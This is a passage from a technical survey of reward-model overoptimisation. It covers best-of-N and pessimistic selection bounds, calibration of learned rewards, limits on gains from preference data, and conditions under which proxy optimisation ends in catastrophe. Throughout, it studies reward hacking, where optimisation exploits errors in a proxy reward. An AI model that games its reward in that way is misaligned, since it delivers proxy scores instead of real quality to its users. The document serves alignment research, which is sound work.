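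| ε | Best N, constants set to 1 | Bound, constants set to 1 | Bound, constants from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 113 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 439 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

With the proof's constants, the bound falls below 1 only when ε is below about 0.03. By the earlier conversion, the reward model would have to rank 95% of response pairs correctly to reach that ε.

Even a guarantee of 0.80 is of limited use, because a developer can get a better one without optimising at all. If true reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 under the reference policy, a policy with C = 10 can beat the reference by at most 0.2 × √9 = 0.6. Returning a single reference response is therefore at most 0.6 worse than π*, and only the last row of the table gives a better guarantee than that.

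The guarantees are stronger for tasks with right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that N samples contain no correct answer is 0.9^N, which falls much faster than C/N. More generally, when worst-case coverage C∞ is bounded, exp(−N/C∞) replaces the first term of the bound. For this problem, the proof's constants bound the shortfall from always answering correctly at 0.67 when ε = 0.05 and N = 31, and at 0.15 when ε = 0.01 and N = 50. A single response has an expected shortfall of 0.9.

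### Lower bounds for best-of-N

In the worst case, the loss does grow with √N. Suppose 97% of the reference policy's responses are worth 0.6, and the proxy scores them correctly. The other 3% are worth 0.03, but the proxy gives them 0.61. Then ε is 0.1, and best-of-100 has a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad response and returning it. On average, it loses about 0.54 relative to a policy that avoids the bad responses, even though that policy hardly differs from the reference (C = 1.03).

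Huang and colleagues prove that such problems exist for every N above a constant, with a loss of order √N·ε. They also prove that, for every N, there is a problem with modest coverage on which best-of-N has a loss of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is 0.046, so best-of-N falls well short of the ideal rate, which is proportional to ε.

The example for the second result has an infinite list of responses. Each is a quarter as likely as the one before under the reference policy, but half as likely under the comparison policy, up to a distant cutoff. Some of the comparison policy's value therefore comes from responses too rare to find with a small N, while a large N makes best-of-N more likely to choose overrated responses.

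The hard problem in this theorem may depend on N, so the theorem rules out choosing N from C and ε alone, but not trying several values on the actual task and keeping the best. This may partly explain why tuned best-of-N does better in experiments than the theory suggests.

### Inference-time pessimism

In best-of-N, a larger N both finds better responses and increases the risk of exploiting the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate these effects with an algorithm they call inference-time pessimism. It has a second parameter, β, which controls how far the output can move from the reference policy:

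1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the samples is exactly 1.
3. Use max(0, (score − λ)/β) as each response's weight, meaning how many times likelier it should become.
4. Go through a fresh set of responses, accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted.

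Responses whose proxy reward is below the threshold get zero weight, and above it the weight increases linearly with the reward. Sampling with these weights approximates the policy that maximises proxy reward minus (β/2)·χ². With a KL penalty, the weights would be exponential in the reward, and the same sampling method could need on the order of exp(1/β) draws.

Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. The threshold is then 0.8, the largest weight is 10, and C is 6.7. The algorithm accepts one response in ten on average. Drawing a million responses instead of a hundred locates the threshold more precisely but doesn't change the policy the algorithm approximates. With a million responses, best-of-N would have a C of about 500,000.

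Once N is at least of order 1/β, up to a logarithmic factor, the suboptimality is at most a constant times

√C·ε + β·C + ε²/β

where C is again the comparison policy's coverage. These are the terms from the χPO argument, and β = ε/√C again brings them down to the coverage lower bound, up to a constant factor. For a fixed β, none of the terms contains N, so no amount of extra sampling can make the guarantee worse. True reward can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the guarantee, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

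If the algorithm reproduced its target policy exactly, the argument used for χPO would give a bound of 2√C·ε. With C = 10, this is 0.63 at ε = 0.1, 0.32 at ε = 0.05 and 0.06 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1, the bound is still no better than the 0.6 for a single reference response. At ε = 0.05 it is better, while the corresponding bound for best-of-N is not.

Pessimism needs more samples to achieve this improvement, about √C/ε before logarithmic factors, or 316 when C = 10 and ε = 0.01. Huang and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid the 1/ε dependence, because when the number of samples N is below about 1/ε, the loss can be of order 1/N whatever rule picks the response.

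These worst-case rates exaggerate the difference between the methods on ordinary score distributions. In the example with uniform scores, the ideal pessimistic policy averages a proxy score of 0.933. Best-of-13, which has nearly the same coverage coefficient (6.8), averages 0.929.

### Experiments with language models

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, on the harder MATH dataset, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and compared best-of-8,192 with pessimism at the best β they tried. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model, for the smallest and largest of their four reward models.

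| Base model | Best-of-N, 1.4B reward model | Pessimism, 1.4B | Best-of-N, 8B reward model | Pessimism, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

Pessimism prevented the losses from the weak reward model but did no better than best-of-N with the strong one. For Mistral-7B with the strong reward model, it scored about ten points lower than best-of-N, far more than the standard errors of 1.8. The pattern was the same for Mistral-7B on MATH. With the weak reward model, accuracy fell by 20.1% under best-of-N and rose by 10.3% under pessimism. With the strong one, it rose by 102.1% under best-of-N and 91.4% under pessimism. On MMLU, most differences were within the standard errors.

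The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at a very large value. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well. They attribute this to all three tasks scoring answers as right or wrong, the case where best-of-N is already close to optimal. They expected a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, but their small test on AlpacaEval 2 was too noisy to show one.

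*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that inference-time pessimism is too conservative because it penalises every departure from the reference policy alike. Its method instead penalises unusual responses. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, then subtracts a multiple of the network's prediction error from each response's score. On GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the accuracy of best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

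Choosing the response with the lowest prediction error, and ignoring the reward score, gave 80.3% at N = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, this method scored 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for combining the two and 1.7% for the reward model alone. The penalty therefore seems to work partly as a better measure of quality than this reward model, as well as a correction for its errors. The theoretical guarantee covers only a simplified linear setting.

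### Replacing reward error with disagreement

All the bounds so far for best-of-N and pessimism depend on ε, which can't be measured from preference labels. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) replaces ε with q, the share of pairs of reference responses that the proxy and the true reward rank differently. Unlike ε, q can be measured directly from comparisons. The paper also replaces average reward with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a policy's response beats one from the reference.

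Since best-of-N raises no response's probability more than N-fold, its win rate under the proxy differs from its true win rate by at most N·q. The full bound on its shortfall against π*, up to a constant, is

N·q·log(1/q) + (the probability that π* loses if its ratio to π_ref may not exceed N/log(1/q))

Sriraman and Block prove that, among selection methods, tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor. A rare response that is far worse than the rest lowers win rate no more than one that is slightly worse, so the cases in which best-of-N did badly no longer arise. But win rate therefore also leaves out how bad a response is, which matters when some bad responses are dangerous.

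They also analyse a variant that picks at random from the top 1/M of the samples. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, for example, it returns one of the 100 highest-scoring responses. No response becomes more than about M times as likely, so drawing more samples doesn't increase the risk. They show that χ² pessimism can be arbitrarily worse than this rule when win rate is the goal.

Even with measurable inputs, the bound is informative only if the reward model is very accurate. By the proxy's scores, best-of-N beats a reference response N/(N + 1) of the time if there are no ties. Subtracting N·q leaves more than 50% only if q is below 1/12, so the reward model must rank more than 91.7% of pairs correctly. At 83% accuracy, the guaranteed win rate of best-of-2 is 33%, which is worse than the 50% from returning a single response. Noisy labels would raise the measured q and lower the guarantee further.

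### When a gain can be certified

Bakshi and Bose get more out of the centred coverage bound, in which the true gain is at least

proxy gain − σ_e·√χ²

The weighting of the candidates can be chosen to make this guarantee as large as possible. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the proxy gain is at most σ_p·√χ², where σ_p is the standard deviation of the proxy scores. Some weighting can therefore guarantee a gain whenever the error spread σ_e is smaller than σ_p. Otherwise none can, and the safest choice is not to select at all.

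The best weights have the same form as in inference-time pessimism, max(0, (score − c)/λ), with c chosen so that they average 1. The remaining question is how small to make λ, since a smaller λ means harder selection. Increasing √χ² by a small amount adds λ·√χ² times that amount to the proxy gain, and subtracts σ_e times that amount from the guarantee. Selection should therefore become harder until

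λ·√χ² = σ_e

Everything on the left can be computed from the weights, so σ_e is the only unknown.

Rescaling the true reward to fit the proxy as closely as possible makes σ_e equal to σ_p·√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation over the candidates. A gain can then be certified whenever ρ is positive, but certifying a usefully large gain takes a higher correlation, especially when the search is intensive. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 256 plans typically scores about 2.8 standard deviations above average, but √χ² is about 16, so the guaranteed gain is positive only if ρ is above 0.98. As the number of plans N increases, the guarantee gets worse because the top score grows far more slowly than √N.

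For a language model with normally distributed scores, ρ = 0.87 and a true-reward standard deviation of 0.2, the optimal weights guarantee a true gain of 0.123. Best-of-N is simpler and guarantees almost as much, with a maximum of 0.120 at N = 7. Unlike the bounds based on ε and C alone, this bound is usable at realistic accuracy, though only for very mild optimisation.

### Calibrating a robot planner

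Bakshi and Bose test the rule on simulated robots. Their planner starts with a policy cloned from recorded behaviour, such as scripted demonstrations. At each step it simulates 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan, scores each with the learned reward, and executes the first action of their weighted average. To set σ_e, it uses a one-off calibration:

1. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans.
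2. If the learned reward agrees on a share a of the pairs, estimate the correlation as ρ = sin(π(a − 1/2)), as in the earlier conversion from accuracy.
3. At each step, set σ_e to √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the current scores, and choose λ by the stopping rule. If a is at most one half, give every plan equal weight.

In most of the experiments a simulator did the ranking, using true returns. The table shows average true return, where higher is better.

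| Method | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate slide, 500 synthetic labels | HalfCheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy without a planner | 898 | 898 | 1,111 | 412 | 502 |
| Planner with equal weights | 852 | 852 | 1,051 | 233 | 418 |
| Hard search | 504 | 216 | 436 | 262 | 356 |
| Calibrated rule | 840 | 852 | 959 | 357 | 539 |
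| Hard search with the true reward | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 | 980 | 396 |

The 76% drop mentioned earlier occurred on the drawer task with human labels. The calibrated rule kept 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer task with synthetic labels and 86% on plate slide, and it completed the task in every run. Bakshi and Bose call it the safest fix they tested.

But the rule beat the cloned policy only on Hopper. With human drawer labels, it never searched, so its score is the same as that of equal weights. On plate slide and on the drawer with synthetic labels, it did slightly worse than equal weights. It also searched too little on a window-opening task, where hard search helps. The rule is mainly useful for detecting when a learned reward isn't worth searching against.

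The theorem's guarantee held in a test on individual states. Given the true error spread, the rule lost nothing at any of 2,042 states. Ordinary hard search often had a higher average gain but lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state in each setting. The guarantee is weaker over a whole episode, because the theorem covers only the choice among candidate plans, not the loss from adding noise to them or consequences beyond the 20 steps the planner simulates.

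Accuracy on held-out labels could not have replaced the calibration. The drawer reward trained on 500 labels ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with true return on the planner's candidates was only 0.07. Disagreement among five reward models was also a poor substitute. It underestimated the error spread by a factor of up to 2.8 because models trained on the same labels make the same mistakes.

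The human labels failed because they contained no information about close alternatives, which search has to choose between. They agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where the person chose a winner, but the person couldn't separate 55 of the 300 pairs. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when the researchers ranked all 300 pairs by true return, but in none when they left out those 55 pairs and ranked the rest the same way. Preference datasets for language models leave out the same kind of comparison when they keep only clear winners.

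New labels helped more than any change to the weights. Hard search scored 834 instead of 504 when half of the 500 drawer labels were used for the planner's own trajectories. It scored 975 when the planner also penalised disagreement among reward models.

Best-of-N has the same problem in robotics. With a reward model trained on 500 pairs, picking the best of 16 noisy actions did worse than picking one at random, but with 2,000 pairs, selection helped at every N tested. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports that larger N favoured overrated actions. Choosing randomly, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, helped only modestly at N = 75.

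### Calibration for language models

Calibration should be easier for best-of-N with a language model than for a robot, because the candidates for a given prompt always come from the same reference policy. A developer could have people compare 100 random pairs of responses, without discarding the close ones. If the reward model agrees with people on 83 of the pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate extends down to about 76%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.73. At that correlation, best-of-4 is the best choice and guarantees a gain of about 0.07 if the standard deviation of true reward is 0.2.

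The pairs can come from different prompts. If scores have no ties, √χ² depends only on N, so averaging the error over prompts gives a guarantee about the average gain. That guarantee may not hold for each individual prompt. The conversion from agreement to correlation also assumes roughly normal scores.

One hundred pairs would also probably miss an exploit that appears in one response per thousand. This matters little at small N, since best-of-4 returns such a response at most 0.4% of the time, but best-of-1,000 would return one 63% of the time if the exploit always got the top score.

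The approach doesn't extend to heavily trained policies. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, √χ² is at least 148, while the gain in a normally distributed proxy score is at most 4.5 standard deviations, so a positive guarantee would require a correlation above 0.9995. To cover such policies, a developer would have to repeat the calibration on responses from successive checkpoints and allow only a small policy change each time.

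A simpler way to use 100 comparisons is to compare best-of-7 outputs directly with single responses. If the true and proxy rewards are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.87, best-of-7 should win about 83% of the time, and 100 comparisons would estimate that rate with a standard error of four percentage points. That would answer the question for N = 7 without any bound, whereas calibration can use one set of labels for every N.

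Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method between these two. HedgeTune uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to estimate which N gives the highest true reward. This works because best-of-N selects responses by proxy rank alone, so weighting each response by N·u^(N−1), where u is its proxy rank scaled between 0 and 1, reproduces best-of-N's output distribution. But the weighting shrinks the effective sample size by a factor of C, so a thousand scored responses are equivalent to about 120 at N = 16 and only two at N = 1,000.

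Khalaf and colleagues also state that true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point. This would make tuning easy, but the theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score, and those above the 99th, are worth 1, and all others are worth 0. Average true reward is then

0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.99^N

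which rises from 0.41 to 0.63 at N = 3, falls to 0.29 at N = 25 and then climbs towards 1. The claim does hold when true quality rises and falls only once as proxy score increases.

None of these methods can detect a bias that the reward model shares with the people who check it. Suppose true quality and length are independent and have equal variance, and annotators rank responses by the sum of the two. A reward model that learns their preferences perfectly will match their rankings on every calibration pair, so the estimated error is zero and the rule allows unlimited selection. But the reward's correlation with true quality is 0.71, and at that correlation the guarantee for best-of-N peaks at N = 4 and disappears by N = 13.

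This happened in Bakshi and Bose's experiments. When one author's comparisons calibrated a reward model trained on that author's own labels, the planner relied on it too heavily and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's comparisons, the planner barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Ties contributed to the failure, because both authors called about 70% of the pairs too close to judge, and agreement on the remaining, clearer pairs was misleadingly high. After correcting for ties, the planner succeeded in all 10 runs with the first author's comparisons.

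Bakshi and Bose show that independent labelling mistakes only make the rule more cautious, while shared mistakes can make it overconfident. For language models, the cheapest source of calibration labels is a larger model from the same family as the reward model, but its mistakes are likely to overlap with the reward model's. The same is likely true of annotators who follow the same instructions as the original labellers.

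## How much improvement a preference dataset can support

Calibration measures the error of an existing reward model. Before training one, a developer has to decide how many comparisons to collect and how far to let the policy move. Aouad and colleagues address both questions with one formula that doesn't include reward error. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest possible gain in true reward grows like the square root of the smaller of K and log M.

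### Fine-tuning as selection from a list

The model has n possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response has probability p of being admissible (a candidate answer), regardless of its reward. Rewards are unbounded, so gains are naturally measured in units of σ.

The dataset records which response is better in each of M pairs, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompts to come. The base policy chooses among admissible responses without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The fine-tuned policy sees the labels and the admissible responses before choosing, and its average KL divergence from the base policy can be at most K. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain over μ is at most

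σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The bound holds for noiseless labels and for labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### The two halves of the proof

The first half bounds the gain in terms of K. Under the base policy, the chosen response's reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The fine-tuned policy changes only how the response is chosen, so the KL divergence between the two joint distributions of rewards, labels and choice is the average KL between the policies. The general √KL bound for sub-Gaussian rewards then limits the gain to σ√(2K).

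The second half limits the gain by the size of the dataset. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. The labels say nothing about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. A policy can therefore gain only by choosing labelled responses that the prompt admits, and it can't do better than always finding the best of them. Let Z be the amount by which that response exceeds μ, or zero if none does. For any t > 0, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the admissible labelled responses, where R is a response's reward. There are at most 2pM of these responses on average, and each term averages exp(t²σ²/2), so

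E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM·exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, exp(t·E[Z]) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

The second half doesn't depend on the content of the labels. It would hold even if annotators reported the exact reward of all 2M responses, so the limit is set by how many responses people have looked at, and better annotation can't raise it.

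### A dataset that comes close to the limit

To show that the formula has the right shape, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that concentrates all its comparisons on a few responses. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals the complete ranking. When a prompt arrives, the policy draws a random subset of the admissible ranked responses, with at most e^K members, and returns the highest-ranked one. Choosing one member of a subset of size s costs at most log s nats, so the policy stays within budget. For large K and M, its gain approaches

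σ√(2·min(K, log(p√(2M))))

Since log √M is half of log M, this is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2 when M is large. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the construction ranks 774 responses. The best of them is on average 3.2σ above the mean, compared with an upper bound of 5.2σ.

Choosing each pair based on earlier results would close most of this gap. With noiseless labels and p = 1, a knockout tournament finds the best of 300,001 responses in 300,000 comparisons, for an average gain of 4.6σ. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work.

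With noisy labels, they rank responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. The loss from choosing by this ranking goes to zero as M grows, but the proven upper bound on it is very loose. If the noise reverses about a third of the labels, as in their experiments, the bound falls below 1σ only at around 10⁴⁰ comparisons. The ranking itself would work with far fewer comparisons, because each of the 774 responses takes part in 773 of them.

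### The limit in numbers

The limit on improvement rises with the KL budget only until the budget reaches log(1 + 2pM), where the two halves of the bound meet.

| p | Limit and useful KL, 3,000 comparisons | Limit and useful KL, 300,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2σ, 8.7 nats | 5.2σ, 13.3 nats |
| 0.01 | 2.9σ, 4.1 nats | 4.2σ, 8.7 nats |
| 0.001 | 2.0σ, 1.9 nats | 3.6σ, 6.4 nats |

At p = 1, a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 24%. Raising it by another σ would take about 86 million comparisons. More data helps more when p is small. At p = 0.001, the same hundredfold increase raises the limit by 81%.

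Most of these limits are numerically vacuous. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and σ = 0.2, no policy can gain more than 0.5, or 2.5σ. The limit passes 2.5σ at 11 comparisons when p = 1 and at about 11,000 when p = 0.001, so it is informative only for a small dataset that generalises poorly.

The useful KL budget is also known only to within a factor of two. In the construction with 774 responses, gains stop at 6.7 nats, half of the 13.3 in the table. The theory does not determine where between these two figures the best possible method would stop gaining.

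### Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to generate 600 responses to each. Pairing each response with one other gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. As proxies, they trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one pass on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

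They evaluated each proxy by sampling 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applying best-of-N for N up to 8,192. They recorded the highest average gold reward at any N for ten values of M, then fitted a + b·f(M) to the results for four choices of f. They repeated this with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to approximate the optimal KL-regularised policy.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each formula explains, for four of the ten settings.

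| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The abstract's R² range of 97% to 99% covers only the noiseless settings. With noisy labels, R² was between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fitted slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy. The noiseless fit also weakened as the proxies grew, from 99.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97.2% at 4 billion with best-of-N, which weakens the case for extrapolating to larger reward models.

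The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √log M from log M much less well. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, curves of these two shapes with the same endpoints differ by at most about 4% of their total rise. Paired tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels but couldn't separate the two forms for the smallest. Because a and b are free, the fits test only the shape of the curve, not whether the predicted limit has the right size.

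The number of prompts and the number of training steps both increased with M. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The growth may therefore come more from the variety of prompts than from the number of comparisons. Training steps, which rose from one update to 500, are the less likely explanation, because Gao and colleagues found earlier that four passes over the same data left the gold score unchanged, while four times as much data improved it substantially.

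### Independence and generalisation

The experiments fit the formula, but the model behind it can't explain why. In the model, a label gives no information about responses outside the dataset. None of the evaluation responses were in the dataset, so the model, taken literally, predicts no improvement.

A further problem is that the researchers used each training response in only one comparison. If rewards are independent, we can learn only whether each response won or lost that comparison, and the winner of a noiseless comparison averages 0.56σ above the mean. Under this model, the gain would therefore be at most 0.56σ for any M, even on the training responses. The theoretical growth with √log M requires repeated comparisons of the same responses, which the experimental data lacked.

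The measured growth must therefore come from generalisation between similar responses, which the independence assumption rules out. Generalisation can also raise the improvement above the limit. Suppose true reward depends on a single known feature, such as length, and the only unknown is whether people prefer more or less of it. One noiseless comparison reveals which they prefer. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-1,000 then gains 3.2σ, compared with the limit of 1.5σ that the formula gives for M = 1 and p = 1.

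Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts, and say it isn't central to their analysis. That is fair for the shape of the curve, but p is central to the KL budget, because dividing p by 100 changes the budget as much as dividing the size of the dataset by 100. They don't estimate p, and a developer has no obvious way to do so before training. At p = 1, the cap of 8,192 samples would have hidden the effect they were looking for. Best-of-8,192 uses 8.0 nats, so beyond about 1,500 comparisons K would have been the tighter limit, and more data would not have raised that limit. For M to matter over the whole tested range, p would have to be below about 0.005.

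The assumption that rewards are normally distributed seems less important. Gold rewards for the four prompts examined were all skewed towards low values. An upper tail lighter than a normal distribution's would loosen the limit but not invalidate it.

A simpler explanation of the data is that reward models slowly become more accurate as they are trained on more prompts, and the attainable gain increases with their accuracy. If so, √log M is a good empirical summary between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, but there is no particular reason to expect it to hold far outside that range.

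### A limit on gains does not prevent a decline

An upper limit on gains doesn't rule out a policy that returns terrible responses. The same proof does limit losses, since reversing the sign of every reward leaves the assumptions intact. But with 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the limit is a fall of 5.2σ in average reward, which is too loose to be reassuring. The limit also loosens as the dataset grows, because additional labels could be used to train a policy to produce bad responses.

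Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K near log(pM) and warn that a larger budget risks overoptimisation. Their theorem supports the recommendation but not the warning. In the construction, the proxy score of a response is its expected true reward given the labels, so every policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward. Raising K gives the optimiser more policies to choose from and can't make the best of them worse, so true reward levels off and never declines. The experiments don't supply the missing support for the warning, because the fits concern the height of the peak and not the KL at which it occurs. The researchers also located each peak using gold rewards, which a developer doesn't have.

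The budget is also hard to carry over to policy training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* compares several methods with the highest reward attainable at each KL, for a summarisation model and a safety-tuned one. Best-of-N was at or near this maximum for N up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it at every KL tested, even after an extensive hyperparameter search. A PPO run that stopped at log(1 + 2pM) nats might therefore stop well before its true reward peaked.

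Expected reward does not decline in this model because a badly chosen response is only average. If the proxy overrates an unlabelled response, the policy that returns it still has expected reward μ, the same as the base policy. Real language models differ because the reference policy writes fluent text, and an arbitrary string of tokens is far worse.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make this difference the basis of their definition. They define a baseline value, which is what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and an orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it is at or below

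η·(orthogonal value) + (1 − η)·(baseline value)

In their example of a 48-by-48 grid, where people gradually move the world towards a state they like, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half the benefit. In Aouad and colleagues' model the two values are both μ, so this kind of catastrophe can't occur.

Marklund and colleagues also object to theory that measures performance against the best possible policy, because a policy that falls short of the best can still be an improvement. This objection applies only partly to bounds like χPO's, which also compare the trained policy with the reference policy. If those bounds were small enough, they would rule out serious harm.

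### When optimisation ends below the starting point

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes conditions under which a decline is certain. It examines an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy reward defined on outcomes, and how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the agent to do acceptably well.

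Let v be the lowest acceptable value, on a scale where rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let u be the average true reward from optimising a proxy that contains no information, plus half its standard deviation. Let a be the attainability of the easiest outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could bring it about. If rewards are independent across outcomes, and also independent of what is attainable, the proxy must contain at least

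(1/a)·[v·log₂(v/u) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

bits of information about the true reward.

A simplified case explains the factor 1/a. Suppose the outcomes are divided at random into 1/a groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Whoever specifies the proxy doesn't know which group will be attainable, so the outcome with the highest proxy reward has to be good in nearly every group. The bracketed term is the information needed for one group.

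With *v* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons are too few if *a* is below about 1 in 129,000. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that *a* might be one in millions or billions.

This theorem depends on independence as heavily as Aouad and colleagues' does. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The attainability of a group then replaces that of a single outcome. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes are probably attainable in the same environments. Their argument seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent can nearly always reach some outcome in which the power grid keeps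 working, even if it can rarely reach any particular one. If people's preferences depended mainly on such broad features, *a* would be close to 1 and a few bits could be enough.

The two models give different results for an agent with too little data because they assume different starting points. In Marklund and colleagues' model, doing nothing in particular preserves a world that people have already improved, while a strongly optimised outcome is usually one nobody would want. The agent loses the benefit of doing nothing because its proxy scores only outcomes and doesn't reward leaving things alone. A KL penalty indirectly adds that reward.

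Their third theorem concerns such a penalty. For any limit on the proxy's information, however small, some proxy within that limit and some positive strength of optimisation let the agent do better than the best policy chosen without any information. The only condition is that the policies tied for best without information don't always turn out equally good. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the optimisation can be, how large the improvement is, or whether a particular reward model trained on comparisons is such a proxy.
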